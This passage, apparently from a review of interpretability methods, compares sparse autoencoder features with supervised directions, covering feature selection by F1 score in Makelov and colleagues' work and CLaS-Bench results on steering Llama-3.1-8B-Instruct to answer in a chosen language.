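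The method of choosing features also mattered. Makelov and colleagues repeated the changes using the features with the highest F1 scores for the relevant attribute, which amounts to a category match followed by a causal test. The F1 score combines how often the attribute is present when the feature is active with the share of relevant prompts the feature covers. The newer SAEs compared best with the supervised dictionary when the researchers chose features by optimisation, without using the labels. Part of the gap between a category match and its effect can therefore come from choosing the wrong features from an adequate dictionary.

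A later comparison outside grammar favoured the supervised direction more clearly. Lamsiyah and colleagues report results from CLaS-Bench, a 2026 test of methods for making Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language. Differences in means scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance when calculated directly on the activations, and 42.3 when calculated on SAE features. The best settings used layer 20 for the activations and layer 25 for the SAE features, so the SAE may not be responsible for the whole difference.
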